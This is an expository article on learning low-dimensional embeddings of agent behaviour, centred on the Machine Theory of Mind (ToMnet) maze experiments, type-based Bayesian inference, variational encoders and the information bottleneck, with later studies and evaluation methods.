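# Learning low-dimensional representations of agent behaviour and agent types

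## Agents, behaviour records and embeddings

In artificial intelligence research, agent modelling means predicting what an agent will do, or inferring what it wants and knows, from a record of its past behaviour. The agent may be a program, a robot, a person or a language model. One family of methods trains a neural network to compress the record into an embedding, a short vector of numbers, so that agents with similar habits, goals or senses have vectors that lie close together. Researchers use these vectors to predict the behaviour of new agents and to map the population those agents come from.

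*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) sets the problem in simulated mazes with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. In the simplest version, the mazes are eleven squares by eleven. An agent can step up, down, left or right or stay where it is, and the episode ends when it consumes an object. An observer watches several agents. One walks past a green object to reach an orange one on the far side, another heads for the nearest object, and a third, from a later experiment, is blind and walks until it hits a wall, then turns. The observer then sees a new agent for an episode or two and has to predict its next step and the object it will consume in a maze where the walls and objects have moved. Such a short record can be ambiguous. If the new agent went straight to a green object beside its starting square, it may prefer green or may only want to avoid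 walking far, and the two explanations lead to different predictions in the next maze.

### States, policies and types

The state, s, is the full situation at one moment. In the maze, it includes the position of every wall, every object and the agent. An action, a, is one of the five moves. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. A trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one episode. An observer often knows an agent only from a handful of trajectories.

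Many agents operate under partial observability, which means they receive only an observation o = ω(s) of the state s, where the function ω describes their senses. The policy of such an agent is π(a | o), or π(a | o, h) if it also carries a memory h of what it saw earlier in the episode. Some of the agents that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained see only a five-by-five window of squares around themselves. Limited perception can change behaviour as much as a goal does, since an agent that walks past its favourite object may not have seen it. The observer in these experiments sees the entire maze and every move, but not the agent's rewards, its policy or any label identifying the agent.

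An agent type is a lasting property that shapes behaviour across episodes, such as a goal, a skill level, a memory or a field of view. The agent's current position is not part of its type. One agent can have several such properties at once (for example, it may be blind and prefer orange), and a good embedding should recover how these properties vary across a population.

### The older method: a list of types

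An observer can do without an embedding if it already has a list of the kinds of agent it may meet. The idea goes back to game theory in the 1960s, and Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey its later use in artificial intelligence under the name of type-based reasoning. Each entry on the list is a complete model of behaviour, a program that takes the history so far and returns a probability for every available action. A domain expert may write the entries by hand, or the observer may carry them over from earlier encounters. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each type before it has seen anything, and revises it after every action by Bayes' rule. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, write the standard form, in slightly simplified notation, as

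Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) P(θ′), with L(H | θ) = ∏ π(aₜ | Hₜ, θ)

Here θ is a type, P(θ) its prior probability and H the history. The likelihood L is the product of the probabilities that type θ assigned to the actions the agent took, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the types on the list. The result is the posterior, the observer's revised belief.

Suppose the list has two entries, "seeks orange" and "takes the nearest object", with a prior of 0.5 each. At each of three junctions, the orange-seeker turns towards the orange object with probability 0.9, and the other type does so with probability 0.3. One turn towards the orange object raises the probability of "seeks orange" to 0.75, two raise it to 0.90 and three to 0.96. The method is attractive largely because it is this fast, whereas an observer that had to work out a policy from nothing would need far more than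 three moves.

The observer's predictions are also guaranteed to become correct eventually if the agent keeps a single type throughout, that type is on the list, and no entry has a prior of zero. Albrecht and colleagues extend this result from earlier work on repeated games, and note that correct prediction does not imply that the observer knows the type. In one of their examples, two types cooperate as long as their partner does, and after a betrayal switch to permanent defection, one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. After the switch, both behave identically forever, so the observer predicts perfectly but never becomes certain which type it faces. The same gap between predicting an agent and identifying it will matter for embeddings.

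The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. If an agent alternates between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B, then once both actions have occurred, each type has assigned probability zero to something that happened, and the posterior is zero divided by zero. A more common problem is that the agent's true type is missing from the list. Because the posterior probabilities must add up to one, they shift towards whichever listed type is least wrong, and as Albrecht and Stone point out, they don't reveal that the whole list is wrong. The harm caused by a missing type varies. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments in a gridworld pursuit game in which an observer did well without the true types because its list included sufficiently similar ones. Albrecht and colleagues also devised a separate statistical test that lets an observer check its hypotheses during play.

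Lists are also poorly suited to differences of degree, such as how cautious or skilled poker and chess players are. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) describes an intermediate method that keeps the list finite but gives each type continuous parameters, which the observer estimates along with the type's probability. Someone must still decide what the parameters mean and how they enter the policy. A learned embedding removes that step, because training on many agents produces both the dimensions along which agents differ and the function that maps a position along them to behaviour. These dimensions are unlabelled, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent.

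### Encoder, decoder, prior and posterior

The encoder network, z = f(τ), turns one or more trajectories into the embedding z. The decoder network, π̂(a | s, z), takes the embedding and a state and returns a probability for each action. Training adjusts both networks together so that the decoder gives high probability to the actions the agent actually took. If the decoder predicted the same trajectories the encoder received, the encoder could simply copy the agent's actions into z. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) prevents this by computing the embedding from one episode and training the decoder to predict a different episode by the same agent, so that only information that carries over between episodes improves the prediction.

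In a variational method the encoder returns a probability distribution over embeddings where a plain encoder would return a single point. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, set out the standard version. With a trajectory in the place of their general data point, the pieces are these:

- The prior, p(z) = N(0, I), is a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero that describes where embeddings lie before anyone has seen the agent act.
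- The true posterior, p(z | τ) = p(τ | z) p(z) / p(τ), describes where the agent's embedding lies once its trajectory is known.
- The encoder, q(z | τ) = N(μ, σ²), approximates that posterior with a mean μ and a width σ for each dimension.

The posterior over embeddings follows the same rule as the posterior over the list of types, except that the denominator, p(τ), is an integral over every possible embedding instead of a sum over a few types. This integral is intractable for neural networks, so the encoder has to approximate the posterior.

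### KL divergence

Training such an encoder requires a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is the average penalty for predicting with Q when events really follow P. It is zero only if the two are identical. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If an agent always moves left and an observer gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, the divergence of the agent's policy from the prediction is log 5, which is 1.61 nats or 2.32 bits. If instead the agent moves at random and the observer is certain it will go left, the divergence is infinite, because the agent takes actions to which the observer gave zero probability. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense,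 because it depends on the order of the two distributions.

Kingma and Welling use it to get round the integral. The log-probability of the data splits exactly into three terms:

log p(τ) = E[log p(τ | z)] − KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z | τ))

Here E is an average over embeddings drawn from the encoder. The last term cannot be computed because it contains the true posterior, but it is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound, which training raises. The first term rises when the decoder predicts well, and the second penalises the encoder for any departure from the prior.

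The same quantity compares whole agents. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, and when two agents act in the same environment the responses cancel from the ratio. What remains, as Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write it, is a sum over time steps:

KL(Pᵢ ‖ Pⱼ) = Eᵢ Σ KL(πᵢ(· | hₜ) ‖ πⱼ(· | hₜ))

At each step, we compute the divergence between the two policies given the history hₜ and average it over the histories that agent i reaches by its own actions. Differences between the policies therefore count only in situations that agent i encounters. If two agents would behave differently only in a corridor that neither enters, their divergence is zero.

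### Few dimensions, much information

A vector of two or eight numbers is not necessarily a summary of behaviour, because a single number with enough digits can store an entire episode. For example, if the five maze actions are written as the digits 1 to 5, two hundred moves can be stored as two hundred digits after a decimal point. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) extends this to arbitrary data. A thousand values at 8 bits each make a binary string of 8,000 bits, or one number with about 2,400 decimal digits. Multiplying the number by 2⁸ and discarding the whole part shifts the string along by one value, so repeating this step recovers the dataset in order. Boué notes that such a number cannot be used to predict anything beyond the data stored in it.

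Computers do not keep 2,400 digits, but ordinary precision is enough to identify every training agent. According to a calculation in *GILBO* (2018), a 32-bit number spread over the range from −1 to 1 carries 26 bits, so eight of them carry 208. Seven bits are enough to give each of 120 agents an arbitrary serial number. A decoder that had memorised how the agent with each serial number behaves would predict the training agents well, even though the vectors had no order.

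Whether trained networks use this capacity is a separate question. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that up to 1,568 tokens of text (words or pieces of words) can be recovered from one input vector of a language model, though that vector has far more dimensions than an agent embedding. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), suggests that the recovery can work by steering the model in a brittle way, without giving it information it can use flexibly. So a vector may hold a lot of information in a form that is useful only for reproducing what was stored.

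Noise limits how much information an encoding can hold about its input. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that, under fairly general conditions, a network layer without noise retains infinite information about an input that is at least partly continuous. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) names added noise as one way to restrict what an encoding can store. A variational encoder adds noise by passing the decoder a random draw from N(μ, σ²). If the means of two trajectories differ by much less than σ, the decoder receives practically the same distribution for both, so the fine digits of μ are useless.

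Without the KL term, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the encoder's noise can shrink away and the encoder can collapse into a deterministic map. For one dimension, the term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. A dimension that ignores the agent, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, adds nothing to the loss. One that places the agent at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1 adds 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits, which better predictions must offset. An information bottleneck gives the KL term an adjustable weight. In one population, Rabinowitz and colleagues could make out hardly any structure in eight-dimensional embeddings until they added such a penalty, although the number of dimensions stayed the same.

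### Testing what an embedding has recovered

To test whether embeddings recover the structure of a population, researchers need to know that structure and keep it out of training. In simulation, they define the structure themselves. With people, they usually use a proxy, such as the player's name. They then freeze the encoder and compare its embeddings with the withheld labels.

The test should use held-out agents, whose behaviour played no part in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their observer on 120 agents (three kinds of senses and memory, four favourite objects, ten random starting points for learning) and reported results on 120 others. For agents that interact, Grover and colleagues distinguish weak generalisation, where familiar agents meet in new pairings, from strong generalisation, which is harder because the agents themselves are new. Even in the harder test, held-out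 agents are generally generated in the same way as the training agents, so success with them doesn't show how the method would handle a kind of agent that neither set includes.

Every score also needs a chance level for comparison. Random guessing is right a third of the time with three equally common kinds of agent, and about 8 per cent of the time with twelve combinations of kind and favourite object. If four fifths of the agents are of one kind, an observer that has learned nothing can score 80 per cent by always naming that kind.

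The simplest test is a plot with one point per agent, coloured by the hidden label. If the colours separate, the embedding reflects that label. But a two-dimensional plot may miss structure that lies along a third dimension. Methods such as t-SNE place many-dimensional points in two dimensions by trying to keep near neighbours close together, but they distort larger distances, so the gaps between clusters mean little. Fujikawa and colleagues therefore use t-SNE only for drawing. They find each agent's neighbours in the original space and test whether those neighbours behave more alike than the average pair. Colouring also reveals only the properties that someone thought to label.

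A linear probe measures how well the embeddings separate the labels. It gives each label k a score wₖ · z + bₖ and picks the highest, so the boundaries between labels are flat. The probe can fail even when the embedding distinguishes the types. For example, if one type forms a ring around another, no flat boundary divides them. A probe on a 64-number embedding can also fit almost any labelling of 40 agents, including a random one, so its accuracy is informative only on agents it was not fitted to. High accuracy on those agents shows that the label can be read from the embedding, but not that the decoder relies on it.

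Nearest-neighbour tests give each agent the most common label among the few embeddings closest to it. They need no boundary between types, so they can handle rings and other odd shapes. However, a dimension that varies widely for some irrelevant reason can dominate the distances and hide a dimension that varies less but carries the type. If the candidates include other episodes by the same agent, the test may get the type right merely by matching the agent to itself.

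A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings without using labels. The researcher then checks whether the groups match the known types, or whether episodes by one agent lie closer together than episodes by different agents. Of these tests, only clustering can find a type nobody had in mind, but it will also find types that do not exist, because most clustering algorithms divide a smooth continuum as readily as separate clumps. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a system that clusters trajectory embeddings and treats each cluster as an agent type for training a partner. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but the clusters alone are not evidence that the population has such divisions.

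An embedding can pass all these tests by using a shortcut, a feature that identifies agents in the available data but isn't part of how they decide. Examples include the places where each agent was recorded and the actions it used most often. In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, Kang and Narasimhan (2026) warn that the vector may capture p(s) or p(a), the overall frequencies of states and actions, instead of the intended policy, π(a | s).

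## Machine Theory of Mind: predicting unfamiliar agents from past episodes

Much of the work on agent embeddings derives from ToMnet, the network that Rabinowitz and colleagues built for their maze problem. It is named after "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others. Earlier systems usually used a hand-written model of how agents plan to infer their goals from their actions. ToMnet instead learns from many examples to make predictions about an agent from a few episodes of its behaviour.

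### Three networks

The character net reads the agent's past episodes. Its input at each time step is a stack of 11 × 11 grids, which record the walls, each object, the agent's position and the action it took. A convolutional network, the kind commonly used for images, processes each step, a recurrent network runs through the steps in order, and the result is a vector of two or eight numbers for that episode. The character embedding is the sum over episodes:

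e = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τₙ)

Adding the vectors makes the order of the episodes irrelevant. It also suits the way evidence about a fixed type accumulates under Bayes' rule, where the log-probability of a type is, up to a constant, the log of its prior plus one term for each episode. *ToMCAT* (2025), which extends ToMnet to teams of agents, averages the vectors instead so that the number of past episodes can vary. However, a plain average discards the number of episodes. One episode with a single move to the left has the same average as five such episodes, although five are much stronger evidence of a habit.

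The mental state net takes as input the character embedding and the current episode up to the previous step. Its output keeps the layout of the maze, with 32 numbers for every square. This net matters when the agent's next move depends on what happened earlier in the episode, for example because the agent has a memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues left it out for the random and goal-driven agents described below, which don't need it.

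The prediction net takes the embeddings and a query state, and returns a probability for each of the five actions. It also estimates, for each object, the probability that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode. Its remaining output is a map of the squares the agent is likely to occupy, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a successor representation:

SR(s) = (1/Z) Σₖ γᵏ · 1[sₜ₊ₖ = s]

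The sum runs over future steps k, the bracket equals 1 if the agent is on square s at that step, and Z scales the map so that it adds up to one. The discount γ sets how much weight later steps get. With γ = 0.5, a position ten steps ahead counts about a thousandth as much as the present one, and with γ = 0.99 it still counts 90 per cent as much. ToMnet predicts maps for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

Training adjusts all the nets together to raise the predicted probability of what the agent did, with equal weight on the three kinds of prediction. To check that the prediction net uses the character embedding, Rabinowitz and colleagues shuffled the embeddings, so the net received one agent's vector while predicting another's behaviour. They did this with a later population that included blind and sighted agents. On held-out agents, the average loss for the next action was 0.73 nats with the correct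 embeddings and 1.69 with shuffled ones. Assigning every action a probability of 0.2 would give a loss of 1.61 nats, so a wrong embedding was worse than no information.

### What the weights learn and what the embedding learns

Each training example involves one agent, usually a different one from the last. The training procedure shows the network a few of the agent's past episodes (sometimes none), poses a query about the agent in another maze and adjusts the weights according to the error. Over many examples, the weights come to encode what the agents have in common and how to extract from an episode what distinguishes one agent from the others. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the content of the weights a general theory of mind and the embedding an agent-specific theory of mind. When the trained network is shown a new agent, the weights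 stay fixed and only the embedding changes. Learning about the agent takes a single pass through the network, whereas older methods had to run a computationally intensive search over possible goals.

The two parts correspond to a prior and a posterior, and the loss function explains why. Let x be the record of past behaviour, a the next action, and q the network's prediction. Averaged over the population of agents, the loss is

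E[−log q(a | x)] = H(a | x) + E[KL(p(a | x) ‖ q(a | x))]

The entropy H measures how unpredictable the action is even to an ideal observer, and no network can reduce it. The KL term is zero only when q equals p(a | x), the average of all possible policies weighted by their posterior probability given the record. The best possible network therefore makes Bayesian predictions, with the sample of training agents in place of an explicit prior. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes this as turning a hard probabilistic inference problem into curve fitting.

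That argument applies to the ideal network, and a trained one may fall short of it. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) calls the shortfall the Bayes gap. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes it to limited capacity and imperfect optimisation, which persist even when training data are abundant. The gap can be small on simple tasks. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared networks with exact Bayesian solutions on prediction and gambling problems. The two behaved alike, and their internal computations were similar in the sense that one could approximately simulate the other.

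### Random agents and the Dirichlet distribution

Rabinowitz and colleagues began with agents that ignore the maze altogether. Each has a fixed list of five probabilities, one per action, and draws every move from it. The lists come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one:

p(π) ∝ π₁^(α−1) · π₂^(α−1) · π₃^(α−1) · π₄^(α−1) · π₅^(α−1)

The parameter α controls how unevenly each agent's probabilities are spread across the five actions. With α = 0.01, nearly all the probability usually falls on one action, so one agent almost always goes left and another up. With α = 3, most agents use all five actions. For each value of α, a separate ToMnet trained on 1,000 agents. It saw between zero and ten past episodes of each agent, each cut to a single move, and had to predict the agent's first move in a new maze. The embedding had two dimensions.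 In this experiment only, ToMnet combined the past moves with a recurrent network instead of summing them.

The test is useful because the correct answer is known exactly. Each observed move adds one to the exponent of the corresponding action, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution. If the agent has taken action a on nₐ of N occasions, the Bayes-optimal prediction is

P(a) = (α + nₐ) / (5α + N)

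After one observed move to the left, the probability of another is (α + 1) / (5α + 1).

| Observed so far | Probability of "left" if α = 0.01 | Probability of "left" if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One move, to the left | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Five moves, all to the left | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The same observation is nearly conclusive in one population and almost uninformative in the other. The trained networks approximated these values, including the difference between populations, without receiving α or the formula. Their embeddings also reflected the action counts on which the formula depends. An agent's direction in the embedding space depended on the action it had taken most often. There are five counts and only two embedding dimensions, so some detail may be lost, but a direction and a distance are nearly enough to describe agents that mostly repeat one action.

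An observer trained on one population can predict another badly. After seeing one move to the left, an ideal observer for α = 0.01 gives "left" a probability of 0.96 and every other action just under 0.01. If the agents actually have α = 3, they repeat their move only a quarter of the time, and the observer's expected loss is 3.5 nats, more than twice the 1.61 nats it would get by ignoring the evidence and guessing uniformly. The reverse mistake is milder. An observer built for α = 3 loses 1.4 nats on agents with α = 0.01, where 0.2 was achievable, because it underestimates how often they repeat a move. When Rabinowitz and colleagues swapped populations in this way, each network predicted best on the kind of agent it had trained on.

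Training on a mixture helps if the mixture includes the agents that the observer will meet. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one network on both populations, and it adjusted its predictions to the kind of agent it was watching. If the two populations are equally common, the observer cannot tell from one move which population an agent belongs to, because every first move has a probability of 0.2 in both. After one "left", the best estimate of the probability of another is therefore the average of 0.96 and 0.25, or about 0.61. A second "left" raises the probability that the agent is near-deterministic to 0.79, while a different second move lowers it to 0.05. The network has to infer both the kind of agent and the individual agent's habits from the same few moves, which statisticians call hierarchical inference.

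Such a network may not predict a third population well. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies hierarchical inference in regression problems, tests separately on priors inside and outside the range covered in training. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves a guarantee for shifts in which no environment becomes more than C times as probable as it was in training. The basic reason is that the KL error is never negative, so reweighting the cases by at most C can raise its average by at most a factor of C. If the new population contains a kind of agent that had zero probability in training, no finite C exists and the guarantee does not apply. An observer with a fixed list of agent types has the same problem when a type is missing from the list.

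### Agents with goals

The agents in the next population are goal-directed. Each has its own fixed rewards for consuming the four objects in the maze, again drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so one object usually gives a reward of nearly 1 and the others give almost none. Agents lose 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. They see the whole maze and compute the best route exactly.

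In one experiment, ToMnet saw only isolated moves, up to ten per agent, each from a different maze. Its predictions improved with more moves, but they were better than chance even with none, because all these agents behave alike in some places. For example, they leave corners, and they take an object if it is the only one within reach. ToMnet also predicted that an agent that prefers pink but is shut in a chamber with a blue object will consume the blue one, since that ends the episode and avoids further penalties.

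In a plot of ToMnet's two-dimensional embedding, 100 agents separated by favourite object. Agents about which the network had no information sat in the centre, and the others lay further out. ToMnet never received the rewards as labels, and the preferences were visible even when it had to predict only the next action, not which object the agent would consume. The result is encouraging, but the separation was easy because these agents differed in little except their favourite object, and two dimensions are enough to keep four groups apart.

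Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the cost of each move to 0.5 for 20 per cent of the agents. Two extra steps now cost as much as the favourite object is worth, so these "greedy" agents generally go for whatever is closest. This recreates the ambiguity of the agent that walks straight to a nearby green object. Rough numbers show how much one episode can settle. If an ordinary agent's favourite happens to be the nearest of the four objects a quarter of the time, then seeing an agent take the nearest object raises the probability that it is greedy from 0.2 to

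0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

A long detour, on the other hand, practically rules out an agent that simply takes the nearest object. After one episode in which an agent passed other objects to reach an orange one, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in the next maze. After an episode in which an agent took the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object again. Rabinowitz and colleagues' example mazes show that the network can make this inference, but not how reliably.

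### Beyond gridworlds

Rabinowitz and colleagues note that they worked entirely in gridworlds and that their observer saw the whole state. Both restrictions matter for all the results above. Later researchers have addressed the gridworld restriction more often, with mixed results for ToMnet itself.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of ToMnet on 3D animations modelled on experiments with infants. In each trial, the model first observed an agent's behaviour, such as jumping over a wall to reach an object but giving up when the wall was higher. It then rated how surprising two continuations were, one expected and one surprising, and scored a point if it rated the surprising one higher. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The model received the true positions and types of the objects, so it did not have to interpret images.

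When the training data covered every type of trial, the ToMnet version scored 0.90, almost the same as an individual person at 0.91. When Shu and colleagues left one type of trial out of training and tested on it, the score fell to 0.65. The largest drop, from 0.89 to 0.48, was on trials that required weighing an agent's preferences against the costs it would accept, the kind of inference that had looked so natural with the greedy agents in the maze. In certain trials the agent always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle, and some of the network's earlier success had come from using this regularity instead of the agent's past choices. A rival model, which searched for the rewards and costs that would explain the agent's path, scored 0.94 with a type left out, though it had large advantages, including a physics simulator and the built-in assumption that agents trade rewards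 against costs. Even so, the experiment suggests that what ToMnet learns about costs is tied to the physical situations in which it learned it.

Scale is another difficulty. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 pedestrians on a real campus map with 3,185 locations and used ToMnet as a baseline for predicting each one's destination. They measured error with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and close to 1 for a uniform guess over that many locations. ToMnet scored 0.86 after a quarter of the route and 0.72 near the end. The proposed model, a variational network with three layers of embeddings, scored about 0.10 throughout. Such a low score early on is surprising, since a quarter of a walk usually leaves several destinations open. The test also used new walks by the same 100 pedestrians, so it doesn't measure prediction of unfamiliar agents. The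 three layers are named after beliefs, desires and intentions, but Doering and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training ties them to those things.

The same group (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) took up that problem in a second paper, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They object that ToMnet's embeddings are opaque, with no guarantee that any part corresponds to a preference or a belief. Their model explicitly estimates the agent's preferences among 24 destinations and which destinations the agent believes are open. It then predicts the goal from only those estimates and the current path. For agents whose preferences it had not seen in training, it predicted the correct destination 36 per cent of the time halfway along the route and 57 per cent at the end, about the same as for familiar agents. When the agents also held combinations of beliefs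 that were absent from training, it scored 56 per cent at the end of the route, compared with 42 per cent for a network with the same inputs but no explicit estimates.

Explicit estimates can also be edited. Replacing a preference for attending class with a preference for food shifted the predicted destinations towards places to eat. ToMnet does not allow such direct edits because its dimensions are unlabelled. However, training a model to produce explicit estimates requires the true preferences and beliefs of every agent, which are available from a simulator but not from records of real people.

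*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the embedding with programs. The method uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain an agent's recorded behaviour, then weights them by Bayes' rule according to how well they match the agent's actions. The programs serve as a list of types, as in older methods, but the language model writes a new list for each agent. In a gridworld with ten kinds of scripted agent, the method used 20 observed steps to predict an agent's next ten actions in a different environment. It did better than all the alternatives, including a recurrent network modelled on ToMnet. It also beat its competitors in a household simulator, where the competitors were based on language models.

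The gridworld comparison somewhat favours programs, because the agents were themselves short programs that patrolled, followed walls or collected blocks. Jha and colleagues repeated the test with human players and the programs again did better, but the players were acting out the same ten scripts. Short programs, like the fixed lists, are also less obviously suited to representing differences of degree.

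### An observer with a limited view

ToMnet's observer knows where every wall and object is, so it only has to infer what is going on inside the agent. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much that helps. In its simulated homes, the observer has only its own first-person view and must work out what another agent has seen, knows and will do. The observers are general-purpose AI models that answer questions about video and images, with no learned agent embedding. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 61.1 per cent of 280 questions correctly when given the videos, and 87.1 per cent when given a written record of all the objects, movements and actions instead.

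The 26-point difference only roughly measures the value of a full view, because the change from video to text may also have helped. Even with the complete record, accuracy on questions about how an agent revises its beliefs after someone moves an object rose from 25 to only 45 per cent. The model often attributed a definite belief to the agent when the agent could not have known which object had moved.

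## An information bottleneck that separates agents by kind, goal and field of view

Rabinowitz and colleagues found that two-dimensional embeddings worked poorly when they moved to a more varied population of trained neural networks, some of them blind and some without memory. With eight dimensions, they found no order in the vectors until they added an information bottleneck. They suspected that the prediction net was deep enough to work with almost any arrangement of the vectors, and that nothing else in training pushed the embedding to be compact or orderly.

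### The objective and why it limits information

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant features of a signal x as those that help predict a second variable, y. The relevant features of a speech recording, for example, depend on whether y is the transcript or the speaker's identity. A good code z for x keeps much information about y and little about x. For an observer of agents, x is the record of past episodes and y is the agent's later behaviour, so the positions of the walls in an old maze matter only where they help to explain the agent's choices.

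Mutual information measures how much the code retains. It is the average KL divergence between the codes for one record and the codes for all records together:

I(Z; X) = Eₓ KL(q(z | x) ‖ q(z)), with q(z) = Eₓ q(z | x)

If every record produces the same distribution of codes, the information is zero. The difficulty is q(z), which requires an average over every possible record. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, put a fixed prior p(z) in its place and trained the encoder and decoder to minimise

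E[−log p̂(y | z)] + β · Eₓ KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the loss of the decoder p̂ when it predicts y from a random draw of z. The second is the penalty, weighted by β. In the original formula of Tishby and colleagues, β instead multiplies the information about y, so a larger β means a more detailed code. Other researchers apply the same kind of penalty to an agent's memory or to the information it has about other agents' actions.

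Replacing q(z) with p(z) is safe because the penalty can overstate the retained information but never understate it. The logarithm inside the KL divergence splits into two parts:

log [q(z | x) / p(z)] = log [q(z | x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z)]

Averaging over records and codes gives

Eₓ KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = I(Z; X) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The last term is never negative, so the average penalty is an upper bound on the information. The bound is exact only if the codes, pooled across the whole population, follow the prior.

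The KL term can be much larger than the information the code holds. Suppose two kinds of agent are equally common, and the encoder places one at −1 and the other at +1, with σ = 0.1. The code holds one bit, or 0.69 nats, but the KL term is 2.3 nats. The other 1.6 nats arise because the codes form two narrow peaks, while the prior is a single bell curve. If the encoder widens σ to 0.4, the KL term falls to 1.0 nat, and a random draw is still closer to the wrong kind's mean only 0.6 per cent of the time. The penalty therefore also discourages precision that the decoder doesn't need.

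Alemi and colleagues tried a wide range of values for β on images of handwritten digits. With β near zero, the network became almost deterministic and overfitted. Above about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply because the code held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The lowest error rate was 1.13 per cent, at β = 0.001, compared with 1.38 per cent for an ordinary network. These thresholds don't carry over to other tasks, since they depend on how much the code improves the predictions.

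### What one dimension costs

Rabinowitz and colleagues used a unit Gaussian prior and raised β from 0 to 0.01 over 500,000 training steps. The gradual increase presumably lets the network learn to use its dimensions before the penalty can suppress them.

At β = 0.01, a dimension with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a KL term of 3.8 nats, which adds 0.038 to the loss. Training will keep the dimension only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than that. Otherwise, the dimension will collapse to the prior. Making σ ten times smaller, which amounts to storing one more decimal digit, adds another 2.3 nats, or 0.023 after weighting.

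These amounts are small compared with the improvement from the character embedding. When Rabinowitz and colleagues added a character net to a ToMnet that already had a mental state net, the loss on held-out agents fell from 0.98 to 0.73 for the next action, from 0.30 to 0.14 for the objects consumed and from 2.29 to 2.04 for the map of future positions. The three reductions total 0.66, enough to justify several such dimensions.

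A weight of 0.01 does less to discourage memorisation. An embedding needs at least 2.5 nats to identify which of twelve types an agent belongs to, and at least 4.8 to identify each of 120 training agents. The extra 2.3 nats again add only 0.023 to the loss. But memorisation seems to have brought no advantage in this population. The ToMnet with both nets did about as well on held-out agents as on new episodes by the agents it had trained on (next-action losses of 0.73 and 0.72).

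### Kinds and favourite objects

All the agents in this population received a reward for stepping on a subgoal square and another for then consuming their favourite of four objects. Consuming any of the four ended the episode. The blind agents had a memory but sensed only their own last action and reward. Another kind saw a five-by-five window but had no memory, so it tended to take whatever object it came across. Agents with both the window and a memory explored the interior of the maze and looked for the subgoal.

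With four past episodes of each held-out agent as input, two of the embedding's eight dimensions separated the three kinds of agent and two others separated the four favourite objects. The remaining four had collapsed to the prior. Unused dimensions like these are common in variational networks. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, found on several tasks that training soon divides the dimensions into active ones, which have little noise, and passive ones, which carry only noise and which the decoder ignores.

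The separation is striking, particularly as the observer had no labels for kind or favourite, but the evidence is a set of plots, with no probe accuracy. The population was also easier to separate than it sounds, because Rabinowitz and colleagues reused each trained network for different favourite objects by exchanging colour channels in its input. A network that preferred blue, for example, would then pursue pink in exactly the same way. The 120 held-out agents were therefore 30 networks, each used four times, and favourite object was unrelated to every other habit. In a natural population, goals and habits are often correlated, so an encoder benefits less from storing them separately.

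Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 33 networks for each condition, kept the 20 that earned the most reward and divided those at random into training and test agents, so the observer was never trained or tested on agents that performed poorly.

### Left-hand and right-hand wall followers

The embeddings also split sighted agents without memory into two clusters, a division the researchers had not known about. Different episodes by the same agent generally fell in the same cluster. To find out what distinguished the clusters, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the prediction net the centre of each in turn and compared the moves it predicted from every square of several mazes. The predicted agent circled the maze clockwise with one centre and anticlockwise with the other.

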